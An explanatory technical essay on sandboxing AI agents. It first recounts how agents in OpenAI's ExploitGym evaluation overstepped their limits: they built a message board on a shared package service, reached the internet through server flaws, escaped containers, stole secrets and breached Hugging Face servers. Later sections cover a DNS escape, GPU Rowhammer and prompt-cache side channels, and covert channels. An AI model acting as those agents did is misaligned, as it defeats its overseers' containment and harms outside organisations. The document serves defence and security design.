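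ExploitGym, the evaluation at the centre of the incident, tests whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran it without the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity, to measure what the models could do. The environment gave the models no direct internet access (OpenAI, 2026), but Artifactory had a route to the internet.

Many of the runs also used the same Artifactory login, which let agents write files as well as download packages. Agents in other runs could read those files, all without exploiting any flaw.

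The first messages appeared after tasks went wrong. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet that depended on online documents it couldn't open. It tried to get Artifactory to fetch them, but the attempt failed and left a file there. On 12 May, another agent needed a missing protein database and left a note on Artifactory asking other agents for it: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes, added their own, and began using the service as a message board.

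OpenAI used a separate container for each run, but the shared service let information pass between runs, which Lampson's rules for confined programs would have forbidden. An agent that found a weakness could describe it there for agents in later runs to use. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through a request-forgery weakness in Artifactory, partly by using information from the message board.

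### Three missed warnings

Around 26 May, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access, but the evaluations continued.

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run obtained administrator rights by exploiting a flaw in how Artifactory renewed login tokens. The next day, a monitoring tool detected something scanning the research network for open services. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that its agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.

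The third warning was an outage late on 4 July, when the agents' heavy use of Artifactory made it unavailable. On 5 July, responders found an unauthorised user account and other signs that someone had gained administrator control. They took the service offline and rebuilt it, removed the shared login from new runs, blocked the vulnerable functions and restricted the kinds of request agents could make. However, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or recognise how significant the communication between agents was.

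OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July. Shortly after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet through the rebuilt service, this time through a different, previously unknown flaw. They also rebuilt the message board, putting messages in folder names instead of in files.

The repairs of 5 and 6 July removed particular weaknesses and a login, but the sandboxes could still connect to Artifactory, and Artifactory could still connect to the internet. The agents therefore needed only one new flaw to reach the internet. Cutting either connection would have blocked this route even if the agents had found several flaws.

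Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes these events as signs OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The company acknowledges that, in hindsight, some could have triggered an earlier response.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets, and agents in several runs inferred that it might have solutions to their tasks. On 10 July, one agent found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. Over the next three days, agents combined exposed credentials with flaws in how Hugging Face's servers processed uploaded datasets to run their own commands on 41 production servers. They gained full control of at least one machine, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained credentials for several of the company's internal services.

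Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved. On 19 July, OpenAI received an alert about unusual activity in its own systems. Agents had used a publicly known Linux flaw to escape one of Artifactory's containers and take control of the machine running it. They gained administrator access to a cluster and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. This incident was separate from the Hugging Face intrusion, but investigating it led OpenAI to discover its connection to that intrusion on 20 July.

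In another run that day, agents based on a different model found signing-key material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used it to create new administrator credentials for themselves. Ending a run therefore didn't end the access its agents had gained, because what they had learned remained on the shared service.

Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to cooperate with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company had released in a version with more safeguards, also took part. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved in OpenAI's tests. Those 198 made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were more likely to use the board when OpenAI let them work longer.

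OpenAI calls the incident an outlier caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between them. It found that the system prompt and relaying program used in its products can reduce attacks on infrastructure in ExploitGym by more than a hundredfold. Successful attacks could fall by much less when agents share what they find, because one agent that discovers a route can make it available to all the others.

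### Consequences and repairs

The technical report states that the incident didn't affect customer data or OpenAI's products. Because of the incident, OpenAI shut down the research model and related models, and paused some training for two weeks. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), its largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold in mid-August. OpenAI also paused frontier model runs in research clusters if they could execute code, and has written that the new security standards caused "great cost and delays". The Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed the company.

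Fortune reported that the agents had hacked four services besides Hugging Face. OpenAI's later technical report separates services where agents only used exposed credentials from those where they exploited a flaw, and puts only Hugging Face and one other service in the second group.

On 20 July, OpenAI began requiring all runs in this environment to use microVMs and at first blocked all their outgoing traffic. It cut off access to Artifactory and later removed the service from the environment. The company then set out a longer-term design with two layers of network isolation for high-risk code, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster.

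Each repair addresses a different part of the failure. MicroVMs make it harder for an agent to take over the machine hosting its sandbox, as two agents independently did on 9 July. Removing Artifactory closed the agents' route to the internet, which microVMs alone would have left open. The two network layers protect against a compromised machine changing its own rules. OpenAI had reason to worry about this because on 19 July agents used stolen cloud credentials to create new entry points that might have exposed internal systems to the internet.

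OpenAI staff are now also supposed to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert about it is false. The company claims that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That claim is made with hindsight, and responders did receive the June alert, understood much of what was happening and let the run continue.

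### When the route is already open

In several other evaluations, the models already had a way out. Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security, told OpenAI's models that they had no internet access and asked them to break into a simulated target. But a misconfiguration had connected the test environment to the internet, and the fictional target had the same name as a real website. OpenAI (2026) reported that a model broke into the real site through a basic security flaw, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise.

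Irregular has reported related incidents with other companies' models in the same environment. The Anthropic incidents mentioned earlier also resulted from a misconfigured connection. According to Axios, Meta has disclosed that its models hacked real systems during testing. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) lists Google among the companies with similar problems but does not describe the route Google's models used.

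In an evaluation that began on 25 July, UK AISI asked agents to attack three simulated networks and gave them live internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. The instructions listed the networks agents could attack and some systems that were out of scope, but didn't cover how agents could use the internet. AISI identified 19 events in which models went beyond the test. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved one or more models from another company.

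In one of these events, GPT-5.6 Sol used a GitHub token that another company's agent had left publicly accessible and registered accounts with outside network services. In the other, it made a server in its test environment reachable from the internet. AISI's monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour.

Preventing these incidents calls for different measures. Before an evaluation like Irregular's, staff can check that an attempt to open an outside website from inside the sandbox fails. OpenAI's environment would have passed that test in July because it blocked direct connections. Finding its weakness required tracing what Artifactory could reach. In AISI's case, the connection was supposed to work, and only the instructions and monitoring limited its use. A proxy that allowed downloads only from approved sites would have enforced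 some of those limits but made the test less like a real attack.

### The DNS failure of September 2026

On 20 September, another OpenAI model reached outside systems through a DNS resolver. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”，两个被隔离的AI竟靠CPU缓存暗中传话* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site, gives the fullest description. Researchers had given the model biographical details and clues from a blog and asked it to identify the person. Its search tool found no match, and other search engines didn't help. The model then looked for other connections and found that the environment's DNS service could still contact outside systems.

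The model used this route to question a chatbot on the internet. It asked for the capital of France and got the answer "Paris", then sent the clues about the person. It never identified the person. The researchers hadn't asked the model to test the network limits.

*OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* describes the access as limited and attributes it to a misconfigured resolver, whereas July's route had depended on unknown flaws in a complicated product. Even a narrow connection was useful to the model because it reached a chatbot, which can return the results of much more work in response to a few words. The question itself can also reveal private information.

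OpenAI paused its frontier training to strengthen the isolation and restarted it on 1 October.

### OpenAI's offline environment

On 23 October, OpenAI announced that it had removed live internet access from all frontier model training. It described the new arrangements in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, noting that models in development may not yet have completed their safety training. Anthropic had also begun restricting internet access for its newest models, according to The New Indian Express's *OpenAI to train AI models without internet access*.

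The models now work with a large collection of saved and indexed web pages, which they can search and open in a browser. They still have coding environments and tools for operating a computer. Each task determines which files and services an agent may use, and agents can communicate only with those approved for the task. 虎嗅网 reports that on Linux, the agent's code runs in a restricted container inside a lightweight virtual machine, with firewalls around the physical server.

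An agent can read a saved page from an online shop, but it can't use that page to place an order and see the order appear in its account. Simulated websites can support these actions. WebArena, an independent research project, provides a simulated shop, forum and software development platform that researchers can run on their own servers. If the task is to create a code repository, WebArena checks whether a suitable repository now exists on the simulated site.

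OpenAI removed Artifactory from its research sandboxes, so packages need a similar substitute. Its August plan was to isolate, restrict or replace any supporting service that high-risk code could still reach. Operators can still provide packages by using the offline mirrors from the earlier table or installing common packages before the task starts.

OpenAI says models don't need the live internet for training or for most testing. But in an offline environment, saved pages become outdated, simulated sites take work to build, and an agent can't find information that nobody saved. UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet* notes that it isn't yet known how well models will learn offline compared with on the open internet.

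Missing material may also be a security problem. The agents in May began looking for ways out after their tasks referred to files they couldn't get, and the model in September did so after its searches failed. An offline environment with many gaps could cause more of this behavior. Checking that the saved material is enough to complete each task would therefore help security as well as training.

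虎嗅网 reports that the environment still has outside connections, which OpenAI needs to collect performance measurements, store logs and manage authentication. In one of the company's security tests, an agent that already controlled the host used a permitted connection to the measurement service to reach an authentication function that should have been blocked. It then got that function to request an outside address. As in the July incident, an allowed service made requests that the agent couldn't make itself. OpenAI says it has fixed the problems its tests found.

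Cutting these remaining connections would create an air gap, leaving the machines with no network link to the outside. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that research teams would then essentially have to work inside the data centres. He doubted that the security benefit would justify such a large burden for a company acting alone. An anonymous OpenAI security engineer said that training needs many different resources and that thousands of researchers constantly create and change the environments.

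Their objections are convincing for an entire research cluster, but weaker for a small number of dangerous evaluations. A company could run those on a separate set of machines with the packages and test data already installed, and keep the logs there until staff had inspected them. This would be less convenient and would delay results, but a faulty resolver or compromised package mirror could not then connect the agents to the internet.

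## Sharing GPUs and inference servers

Two programs on the same GPU can affect each other even if neither has a network connection. Providers often put several tenants on one data-centre GPU because it costs tens of thousands of dollars and a small job leaves most of it idle. Suppose the company trains a small sales-forecasting model on the rented server's GPU while the neighbour uses the same GPU to sort medical images. Both programs keep data in the GPU's memory, and neither tenant should be able to read or change the other's data.

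### Four ways to share a GPU

A GPU has dozens of compute units, which read the GPU's own memory through a shared cache. Programs use virtual addresses, which page tables translate into physical locations. The driver, which runs in the host's kernel, gives each program its own page tables. If a forecasting program's page tables have no entry for another program's images, the forecasting program has no address it can use to read them.

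Time-slicing lets programs take turns using the whole GPU. AWS's *Use time-slicing with NVIDIA GPUs on Amazon EKS* calls this the simplest method because it needs no special hardware. NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes* warns that it provides no memory or fault isolation. The page tables still separate the programs' addresses, but no tenant has a reserved share of the memory. The division of time can also be unfair, because the GPU gives every process equal time and a tenant may start any number of processes. A tenant with nine processes gets nine times as much GPU time as a tenant with one.

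NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) runs several programs at once on one GPU. The operator can limit each program to a percentage of the compute units. According to NVIDIA (2021), the programs still share the cache, memory and scheduling hardware, and a fault in one program can stop the others.

Sources differ on whether MPS protects each program's memory from the others. NVIDIA lists memory protection as a feature, while Wang and Oswald (2024), in *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems*, write that MPS lacks the address-space isolation of true virtualisation and doesn't suit systems with several tenants. They may be describing different generations of hardware, because MPS programs shared one address space until NVIDIA's Volta generation of 2017. On any generation, the lack of error isolation is a good reason not to use MPS to share a GPU between strangers.

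Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides the hardware itself. NVIDIA's A100 with 40 GB of memory has eight memory slices of 5 GB and seven slices of compute units. The smallest partition, called an instance, combines one of each, so up to seven tenants can share the chip. Each instance has its own section of the cache, its own memory controllers and its own paths between them. The forecasting program doesn't slow down if the neighbour's program floods its cache. An operator can divide an instance further, but the parts share memory, so separate tenants need separate instances.

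Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026) found in *PAGE404* that containers on different MIG instances of NVIDIA's GH200 still share a kernel driver and a pool of hardware counters, which can leak information about a neighbouring container's activity.

The last option is to give the whole GPU to one virtual machine. The tenant then runs its own driver inside the guest kernel, and no other tenant uses the GPU at the same time. A GPU can read and write the host's memory directly, so the host must restrict it with an IOMMU, hardware that limits which parts of memory a device can reach.

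| Part | Time-slicing | MPS | MIG | Whole GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute units | Shared in turns | Shared, with optional limits | Separate | One tenant |
| Cache | Shared | Shared | Separate | One tenant |
| Memory capacity and bandwidth | Shared | Shared | Separate | One tenant |
| Address translation | Separate page tables, shared hardware | Separate page tables since Volta, shared hardware | Separate page tables, some shared hardware | One tenant |
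| Driver | Shared between containers | Shared between containers | Shared between containers | Tenant's own |
| Errors | Can affect other tenants | Can affect other tenants | Stay within one instance | One tenant |

NVIDIA's vGPU software can give each tenant a virtual machine with its own guest driver, and an operator can combine it with MIG. Nazaraliyev and colleagues note that vGPU isn't available on Arm platforms such as the GH200.

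Tenants who don't trust each other realistically need either separate MIG instances or a whole GPU each. MIG works on certain data-centre models and a few workstation cards, such as the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell. Many cheaper workstation GPUs lack it, so providers can share them only with weaker isolation.

### Data left behind by earlier programs

Page tables control access to the GPU's main memory, but each compute unit also has a small, fast working area called local memory. *LeftoverLocals* (2024) showed that some GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination didn't clear local memory between programs, so one program could read data another had left there, even across containers.

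On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, each run of a GPU program could leak about 5.5 MB. The leaks totaled 181 MB when a language model with seven billion parameters answered a query, which was enough for the researchers to reconstruct its response.

The researchers didn't find the flaw on NVIDIA's GPUs. Apple fixed the flaw in its newer chips, and in 2024 AMD announced a mode that clears local memory between programs, but administrators have to turn it on. A provider that rents out whole GPUs to one customer at a time must also clear everything from them before the next customer arrives.

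### NVIDIA's container toolkit

The software that connects a container to a GPU can also have security flaws. NVIDIA's Container Toolkit runs on the host with administrator rights and makes the driver's files and devices available inside the container. In September 2024, the security company Wiz disclosed that a malicious container image could use the toolkit to reach the host's entire file system (CVE-2024-0132). The toolkit checked a file path, then used it a moment later without making sure it still led to the same place. Supervisors that check file names for a sandbox can have the same flaw.

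NVIDIA's first fix was incomplete, and the company released another in February 2025. In July 2025, Wiz disclosed a separate flaw (CVE-2025-23266) that also let a malicious image take control of the host. The toolkit allowed settings supplied by the image to influence a privileged program outside the container. Wiz, which sells cloud security, estimated that 37% of cloud environments had a vulnerable version.

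Version 1.17.8 and later versions of the toolkit contain all these fixes. MIG wouldn't have prevented the attacks, because the toolkit runs on the host before the container's program starts using the GPU. Running each tenant's containers in a separate virtual machine would have confined the damage to that tenant.

### Bit flips in GPU memory

The page tables themselves depend on the assumption that a program can change only the memory it has an address for. Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge. If a program accesses one row of cells often enough, charge can leak from neighbouring rows and flip bits there. Researchers have studied this effect, called Rowhammer, in ordinary computer memory for more than a decade.

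*GPUHammer* (2025) extended Rowhammer to NVIDIA GPUs by attacking an RTX A6000, a workstation model with GDDR6 memory. TechRadar's *Nvidia warns users some GPUs could be at risk of damaging cyberattack* reports that a single flipped bit cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 1%. One bit can do this because the common 16-bit format for storing weights uses some of the bits as an exponent. Flipping the exponent's highest bit can multiply a weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536, making it large enough to overwhelm the others.

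NVIDIA advised customers to turn on error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits that the GPU can use to repair errors. ECC is optional on cards like the A6000, where it slows programs by up to 10% and takes up about 6% of the memory. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan et al., 2026) found two cloud providers that rented out such cards with ECC off by default.

GPUBreach showed that flipped bits can do much more than ruin a model. NVIDIA's driver keeps page tables in the same memory as users' data, so a flipped bit can change a page table and give a program access to memory that isn't its own. With ECC off, the researchers gained control of all the memory on an A6000. They copied secret cryptographic keys and a language model's weights, and altered the code of a standard NVIDIA library, which cut models' accuracy from as much as 80% to zero.

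They then took over the host, even with the IOMMU on. The IOMMU let the GPU write only to memory the driver had opened to it, but the driver trusted the data there. The researchers corrupted that data to attack the host with the driver's privileges. This attack doesn't require a second tenant, so an agent that can run its own GPU code could in principle use it to escape a container.

Two other attacks made public in 2026, GDDRHammer and GeForge, also reached the host, but only when the IOMMU was off. TechRadar's *Rowhammer attacks have crossed into GPUs and threaten full system control* reports that three research teams worked independently.

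Next, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) showed that ECC does not reliably repair the errors. On these cards, ECC adds one byte to every 16 bytes of data, which lets it correct one flipped bit and detect two. If three bits flip, it may change the data to a wrong value without warning. ECC had been enough against earlier attacks because they caused few errors, rarely close together, but the *GPUThor* attack caused far more.

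| Attack | Bit flips per GB on an A6000, ECC off | Most serious result | Protection in force during that result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Ruined a model's accuracy | No ECC |
| GeForge | 18 | Control of the host | No ECC or IOMMU |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Control of the host | IOMMU |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | Control of the host | No ECC or IOMMU |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | Control of the host | ECC and IOMMU |

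GPUThor claims up to 23,500 times as many bit flips as GPUHammer, but that figure compares GPUThor on an A5000 with GPUHammer on an A6000. On the A6000 alone, GPUThor produces about 7,200 times as many flips as GPUHammer and 151 times as many as GDDRHammer. GDDRHammer's count is uncertain, since TechRadar gives 129 flips per memory bank and Lin and colleagues give 94.8. With either count, the increase is large enough to make multiple errors in the same 16 bytes a practical problem.

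With ECC on, the attack caused an uncorrectable error on the A6000 about once an hour. Each error stopped every program on the GPU until somebody reset it. A cloud provider takes about 0.3 hours on average to do a reset, so the GPU would be out of service for 0.3 of every 1.32 hours, or 22.7% of the time. The GPU also retires the damaged row of memory after each error. It runs out of spare rows at the ninth error in one bank, which the attack reached in less than 18 hours. Under NVIDIA's policy, the card then counts as defective.

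The researchers also gained administrator rights on the host with ECC on. They needed about four days to find suitable errors on their card, and then less than two minutes to gain control of the GPU's memory. A single silent error was enough even with the IOMMU on. They could also use errors that ECC detected, because the GPU kept running for about 10 milliseconds before stopping. However, taking over the host in that time required the IOMMU to be off.

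These results cover four workstation models from one generation, the A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. The attack caused no bit flips on the newer GDDR6 cards that the researchers tried, or on GPUs with high-bandwidth memory, which NVIDIA uses in its main data-centre products for AI. None of the four affected cards supports MIG, so the results don't show whether bit flips can cross from one MIG instance to another. They are a strong reason not to share the affected cards, but they don't show that the large clusters used to train frontier models are vulnerable.

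In August 2026, NVIDIA updated its advice to recommend ECC and IOMMU protection together, data-centre products where security matters most, and monitoring for memory errors and unexpected resets. OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computing capacity for researchers, passed the advice on to its members. A new driver alone can't fix the problem, because the flaw is in the memory chips.

Some customers can't follow this advice. The cloud provider that Lin and colleagues rented the three smaller cards from offered no way to turn on ECC. Monitoring has gaps too, because the corrected-error counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and silent errors don't trigger row retirement. According to TNW's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*, the researchers advise against sharing a physical GPU between untrusted tenants at all.

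### Stored prompts on an inference server

MIG can separate an inference server from other programs, but only the server's own software can keep its many customers apart.

A language model reads a prompt as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, the model computes a set of numbers that it uses to process later tokens. These numbers depend only on the token and the text before it, so if two prompts begin with the same 4,000 tokens, the numbers for those tokens are the same in both. A server can store them after the first prompt and reuse them for the second, which saves computing time and lets the answer start sooner. Developers call this prompt caching or prefix caching.

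Suppose a server processes 10,000 prompt tokens a second. A new 4,000-token document delays the first word of the answer by 0.4 seconds, while a stored one causes almost no delay. If all customers share the stored numbers, anyone who sends the document and gets a fast answer can infer that another customer sent it recently. This timing difference is a side channel, and the other customer may never find out that someone used it.

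The match has to start at the first token, so a stranger can't search for a phrase in the middle of a private letter. The risk is greater for mostly standard text, such as a medical form where only the name and diagnosis vary, because there are fewer possibilities to try.

In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025), Gu, Li and colleagues tested 17 commercial providers for prompt caching in September and October 2024. They sent prompts that should match stored text and prompts that should not, then tested statistically whether response times differed between the two groups. To find out who shared the stored text, they sent the original prompt and the repeat from the same account, from two accounts in one organisation, or from accounts in different organisations. They detected caching at eight providers. Seven of these, including OpenAI, shared the cache between all customers.

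The test is better at detecting caching than at ruling it out, because a provider may cache prompts without a measurable difference in speed, for instance if the network adds too much random delay or the repeated prompt goes to another server. The researchers reported their results to the providers before publication, and at least five made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or documenting their policies.

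In *I Know What You Asked*, Wu and colleagues (2025) recovered other users' prompts piece by piece, checking each guess before extending it, rather than guessing a whole prompt at once. The attack worked on open-source server software that shared stored text between users. The researchers controlled the test server, so real services with more traffic and random delays would be harder to attack.

The main remedy is to separate the stored text by customer. vLLM, a widely used open-source inference server, lets the operator add a different secret value to each customer's requests, so that identical text from two customers does not match. The server then has to process a public document again for each customer who sends it. This probably removes only a modest part of the benefit of caching, because much of that benefit comes from one customer sending the same long instructions with every request.

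Organisations don't share caches, according to OpenAI's current documentation. Anthropic announced that from February 2026 each workspace within an organisation would have its own cache. If a company's agents all use one account, and the personnel department's assistant shares a cache with the coding agent, the coding agent might be able to check whether the assistant has recently processed a particular document. The company can prevent this by giving them separate workspaces.

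### Confidential computing

The protections described so far depend on a trustworthy host, because the host holds the page tables, runs the driver and can read a virtual machine's memory. A customer may not want to trust it, since a dishonest administrator or an attacker who has taken over the hypervisor could copy customer records or model weights. Confidential computing uses the processor to protect a workload from the host.

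The protected area is called a trusted execution environment. Some designs, such as Intel's SGX, protect part of a single program, which developers must split into trusted and untrusted parts. Newer ones, such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect a whole virtual machine. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor can't read. The host can still stop the virtual machine or prevent it from starting, but it shouldn't be able to read its data.

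Encryption alone wouldn't tell the customer whether the host had started the right software. For this the processor provides attestation, a signed statement about what is running. If the company wants to train its forecasting model on encrypted sales records, the process works roughly as follows:

1. The host starts the virtual machine. The processor computes a fingerprint of its initial software.
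2. The GPU produces its own signed report, which identifies the chip, its firmware and whether its confidential mode is on. Software in the virtual machine checks the report and sets up an encrypted connection to the GPU.
3. The virtual machine asks the company's key service for the key to the sales records and includes a report signed by the processor.
4. The key service checks that the signature comes from a genuine processor, that the report is fresh and that the fingerprint is on the company's list of approved software.
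5. If everything matches, the service encrypts the key so that only this virtual machine can use it. The machine then decrypts the records and starts the training.

If the provider had added a program that copied the records, the fingerprint would change and the service would not release the key. The company still has to trust the manufacturer, whose keys sign the reports. Wang and Oswald point out that these systems are hard to analyse rigorously or prove secure. Most designs for GPUs rely on the processor's trusted environment to protect the GPU driver, so breaking the processor's protection can expose the GPU's work as well.

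On NVIDIA's H100, encryption covers traffic between the processor and the GPU but not the GPU's own memory. To protect that memory, NVIDIA relies on access controls in the chip and on the memory being in the same package, where it is difficult to tap. Wang and Oswald nevertheless list memory encryption among the features of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. NVIDIA advertises confidential computing for up to seven MIG instances on Hopper and Blackwell GPUs.

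Because calculations inside the GPU run at normal speed, the slowdown depends mainly on how much data moves in and out. Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPU*, measured a slowdown of less than 5% for most typical language-model queries, and almost none for large models with long inputs. They work for Phala, which sells confidential computing. Jobs that constantly exchange data with the CPU, or often load new models, would slow down more.

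Confidential computing does not restrict what the program inside can do. If the coding agent runs in a protected virtual machine with the customer database and an internet connection, it can still send the records out. Attestation shows which software started, but that software may have flaws or later follow an injected instruction. The protection can also hinder oversight, because the provider cannot inspect the machine's memory for signs of an attack. A company that runs an agent this way still needs a sandbox, network limits and its own monitoring.

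### Physical attacks and the vendors' replies

In 2025, several teams showed that someone with access to the hardware could defeat the memory encryption cheaply. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2025) described a device that sits between the processor and its DDR5 memory, the current standard for servers, and records the encrypted traffic. The device cost less than $1,000 to build. The encryption always turned the same data at the same location into the same encrypted text, and the researchers used these repetitions to extract secret keys from fully updated Intel and AMD systems.

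The stolen keys included those that sign attestation reports. An attacker with one of these signing keys could make an unprotected machine look genuine, and the key service in the example might then release the key to the sales records. The researchers also showed that an attacker could convince a customer that an AI job was running under NVIDIA's GPU protection when it wasn't. They did this by breaking the processor's protection, without tapping the GPU's memory.

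Two other attacks from 2025 targeted systems with the older DDR4 memory. WireTap extracted an attestation key from Intel's SGX. Battering RAM worked against both SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP, using a device costing about $50 that behaved normally at startup and later redirected memory accesses.

Intel and AMD replied that such physical attacks are outside these products' threat models, and AMD said it didn't plan a fix for *TEE.fail*. This is consistent with their promise to protect mainly against hostile software on the host. Stronger encryption could hide the repetitions and detect altered data, but it would need extra memory and slow down access.

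The exclusion matters because the provider has physical control of the machine. Companies still get useful protection against a compromised hypervisor or a remote administrator, but much less against the provider itself. An attestation report doesn't show who can open the server, so a company that distrusts the provider has to rely on locks, cameras and staff checks at the data centre, and on the manufacturer to revoke a stolen signing key once somebody discovers the theft.

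## How covert channels work

File permissions, page tables and firewalls control access to things the system keeps track of, such as files, memory and network connections. But programs on one machine also affect each other in ways that access rules don't cover. If the coding agent fills the server's disk, the neighbour's next attempt to save a file fails, and the neighbour learns something about the agent without opening any of its files.

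Kemmerer's *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* (1983) defines a channel as overt if it uses an object meant to hold data, such as a file or a buffer. Covert channels use something not meant to hold data. Even perfectly enforced access rules don't stop them, because neither the sending program nor the receiving one makes a forbidden request.

Covert channels matter only once the obvious routes are closed. An agent with an open internet connection doesn't need one. *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993) points out that the same is true under discretionary access control.

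### Noninterference

In *Security Policies and Security Models*, Goguen and Meseguer (1982) defined what it means for no information to pass from one group of users to another. They treat the system as a machine whose current state determines what each user sees. Users, who may be people or programs, enter commands that can change that state. One group doesn't interfere with another if deleting all the first group's commands from the machine's history wouldn't change what the second group sees.

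Let w be the sequence of commands since the machine started, and purge(w) the same sequence without the commands of group G. Let out(w, u) be what user u sees after w. Then G does not interfere with group G′ if

out(w, u) = out(purge(w), u)

for every possible sequence w and every user u in G′.

Suppose G contains only the coding agent and G′ contains only a helper program with access to public data. If w is "the agent creates a file, then the helper lists a folder", then purge(w) is "the helper lists a folder". The helper must get the same list whether or not the agent creates the file.

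The definition covers the whole history because the agent's command might affect the helper only after a delay, which a check of the helper's next output would miss. Nobody can test every possible history, but Goguen and Meseguer proved in 1984 that checking each command individually is enough. Two states are equivalent for the helper if no later commands could make the helper's outputs differ. The analyst has to show that each command by the agent leaves the machine in a state equivalent, for the helper, to the previous one.

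Such a proof depends on the model of the machine. *Noninterference*, a set of lecture slides from Purdue University, lists assumptions that the definition leaves unstated. One is that the machine holds no sensitive information at the start. If the customer database was already on the disk and the system showed it to the helper, the system would still pass, because deleting the agent's commands wouldn't change what the helper sees. Another is that users learn only from the outputs in the model. If the model leaves out how long each reply takes, the proof doesn't cover leaks through timing.

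Noninterference is also too strict for some ordinary functions. A public program that adds a record to a secret database usually needs confirmation that the record arrived, so it can resend the record if it didn't. But that confirmation passes from the secret side to the public side, and a program on the secret side can encode data in how long it delays the reply. *Covert Channels* (Moskowitz and Kang, 1994) uses a case like this to argue that practical high-security systems can never eliminate covert channels.

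### A leak that breaks no access rule

A system can obey the Bell–LaPadula rules and still violate noninterference. Gligor describes a covert channel based on how Unix removes folders. Suppose the agent runs at the secret level and the helper at the public level. A public folder contains an initially empty secret subfolder. Unix removes a folder only if it is empty.

The agent creates a file in the secret subfolder to signal a 1, or leaves the subfolder empty to signal a 0. The helper then tries to remove the subfolder and reads an error as 1 and success as 0.

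Each step passes the access checks. The agent writes to a folder at its own level. The helper changes the public folder's list of contents, which is at the helper's own level, and never reads the secret subfolder. Removing the subfolder alters a secret object, but the rules allow a public program to write to secret objects.

The system fails the noninterference test because the agent's actions affect what the helper sees. When the helper tries to remove a folder, it gets an error if the agent has created a file there and succeeds otherwise. This difference conveys one bit, and the two programs can send more by repeating the exchange with new folders.

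Multics, an operating system from the 1960s, let users remove folders that still had files in them, so it didn't have this channel. Changing Unix to do the same would close the channel, but existing programs rely on Unix refusing to remove such folders.

### Storage and timing channels

In a storage channel, the sender changes something the system records and the receiver detects the change. For example, the agent either creates a file called "draft" in a shared folder or doesn't, and the helper learns which by trying to create a file with the same name. This works even if the rules prevent the helper from opening the agent's file. Under Goguen and Meseguer's definition, if the file didn't exist at the start, the system would have to keep reporting to the helper that it doesn't exist, whatever the agent did. One way to do this is to give each security level its own set of names.

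In a timing channel, the sender changes how long something takes. Suppose the agent and the neighbour's job share a disk. The agent either reads from it heavily or leaves it idle, while the neighbour's job times a small read of its own. That read returns the same data either way, but it might take 2 milliseconds on an idle disk and 10 on a busy one.

Moskowitz and Kang distinguish storage channels from timing channels by what the receiver sees. In a storage channel, the receiver gets different replies that all take the same time, while in a timing channel it gets the same reply at different times. Many real channels mix the two, and Gligor sees no fundamental difference between them in theory.

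A designer can often close a storage channel by changing how the system handles names, locks or error messages, but timing channels through a processor, memory connection or disk remain under any operating system that lets the two programs share the hardware. A developer writing on Multicians, a website about Multics, concluded that "any dynamically shared resource is a channel". He had watched a demonstration in which one process repeated what somebody typed into another, with an occasional X among the letters.

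### What a channel needs

According to Kemmerer, a storage channel needs four things:

- a shared resource with some property that both programs can access, such as the list of names in a folder
- a way for the sender to change that property
- a way for the receiver to detect the change
- a way to start the exchange and keep its steps in order.

For a timing channel, the sender must be able to change how long the receiver waits, and both programs need a clock or something that works as one.

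The last item on the list is synchronisation. If the helper checks the name twice before the agent sends its next bit, it counts one bit as two. The sender therefore has to know when the receiver has read a bit, and the receiver has to know when the next one is ready. They can solve both problems by agreeing on fixed times. Under the Bell–LaPadula rules, a receiver at the public level may send ordinary messages up to a sender at the secret level, so only the sender's signals have to be covert.

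The sender must also cooperate, but the person running it needn't know. Kemmerer had in mind a malicious program that somebody runs in good faith. A coding agent that follows an injected instruction would be in the same position. OpenAI's agents communicated much more easily when they left messages for each other on the company's package service, because it accepted whole files and folder names.

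### Kemmerer's shared resource matrix

Before 1983, analysts mostly found covert channels by intuition. Kemmerer proposed a table with a row for each property of a shared resource and a column for each operation. The analyst writes R where an operation refers to a property, and M where it modifies the property.

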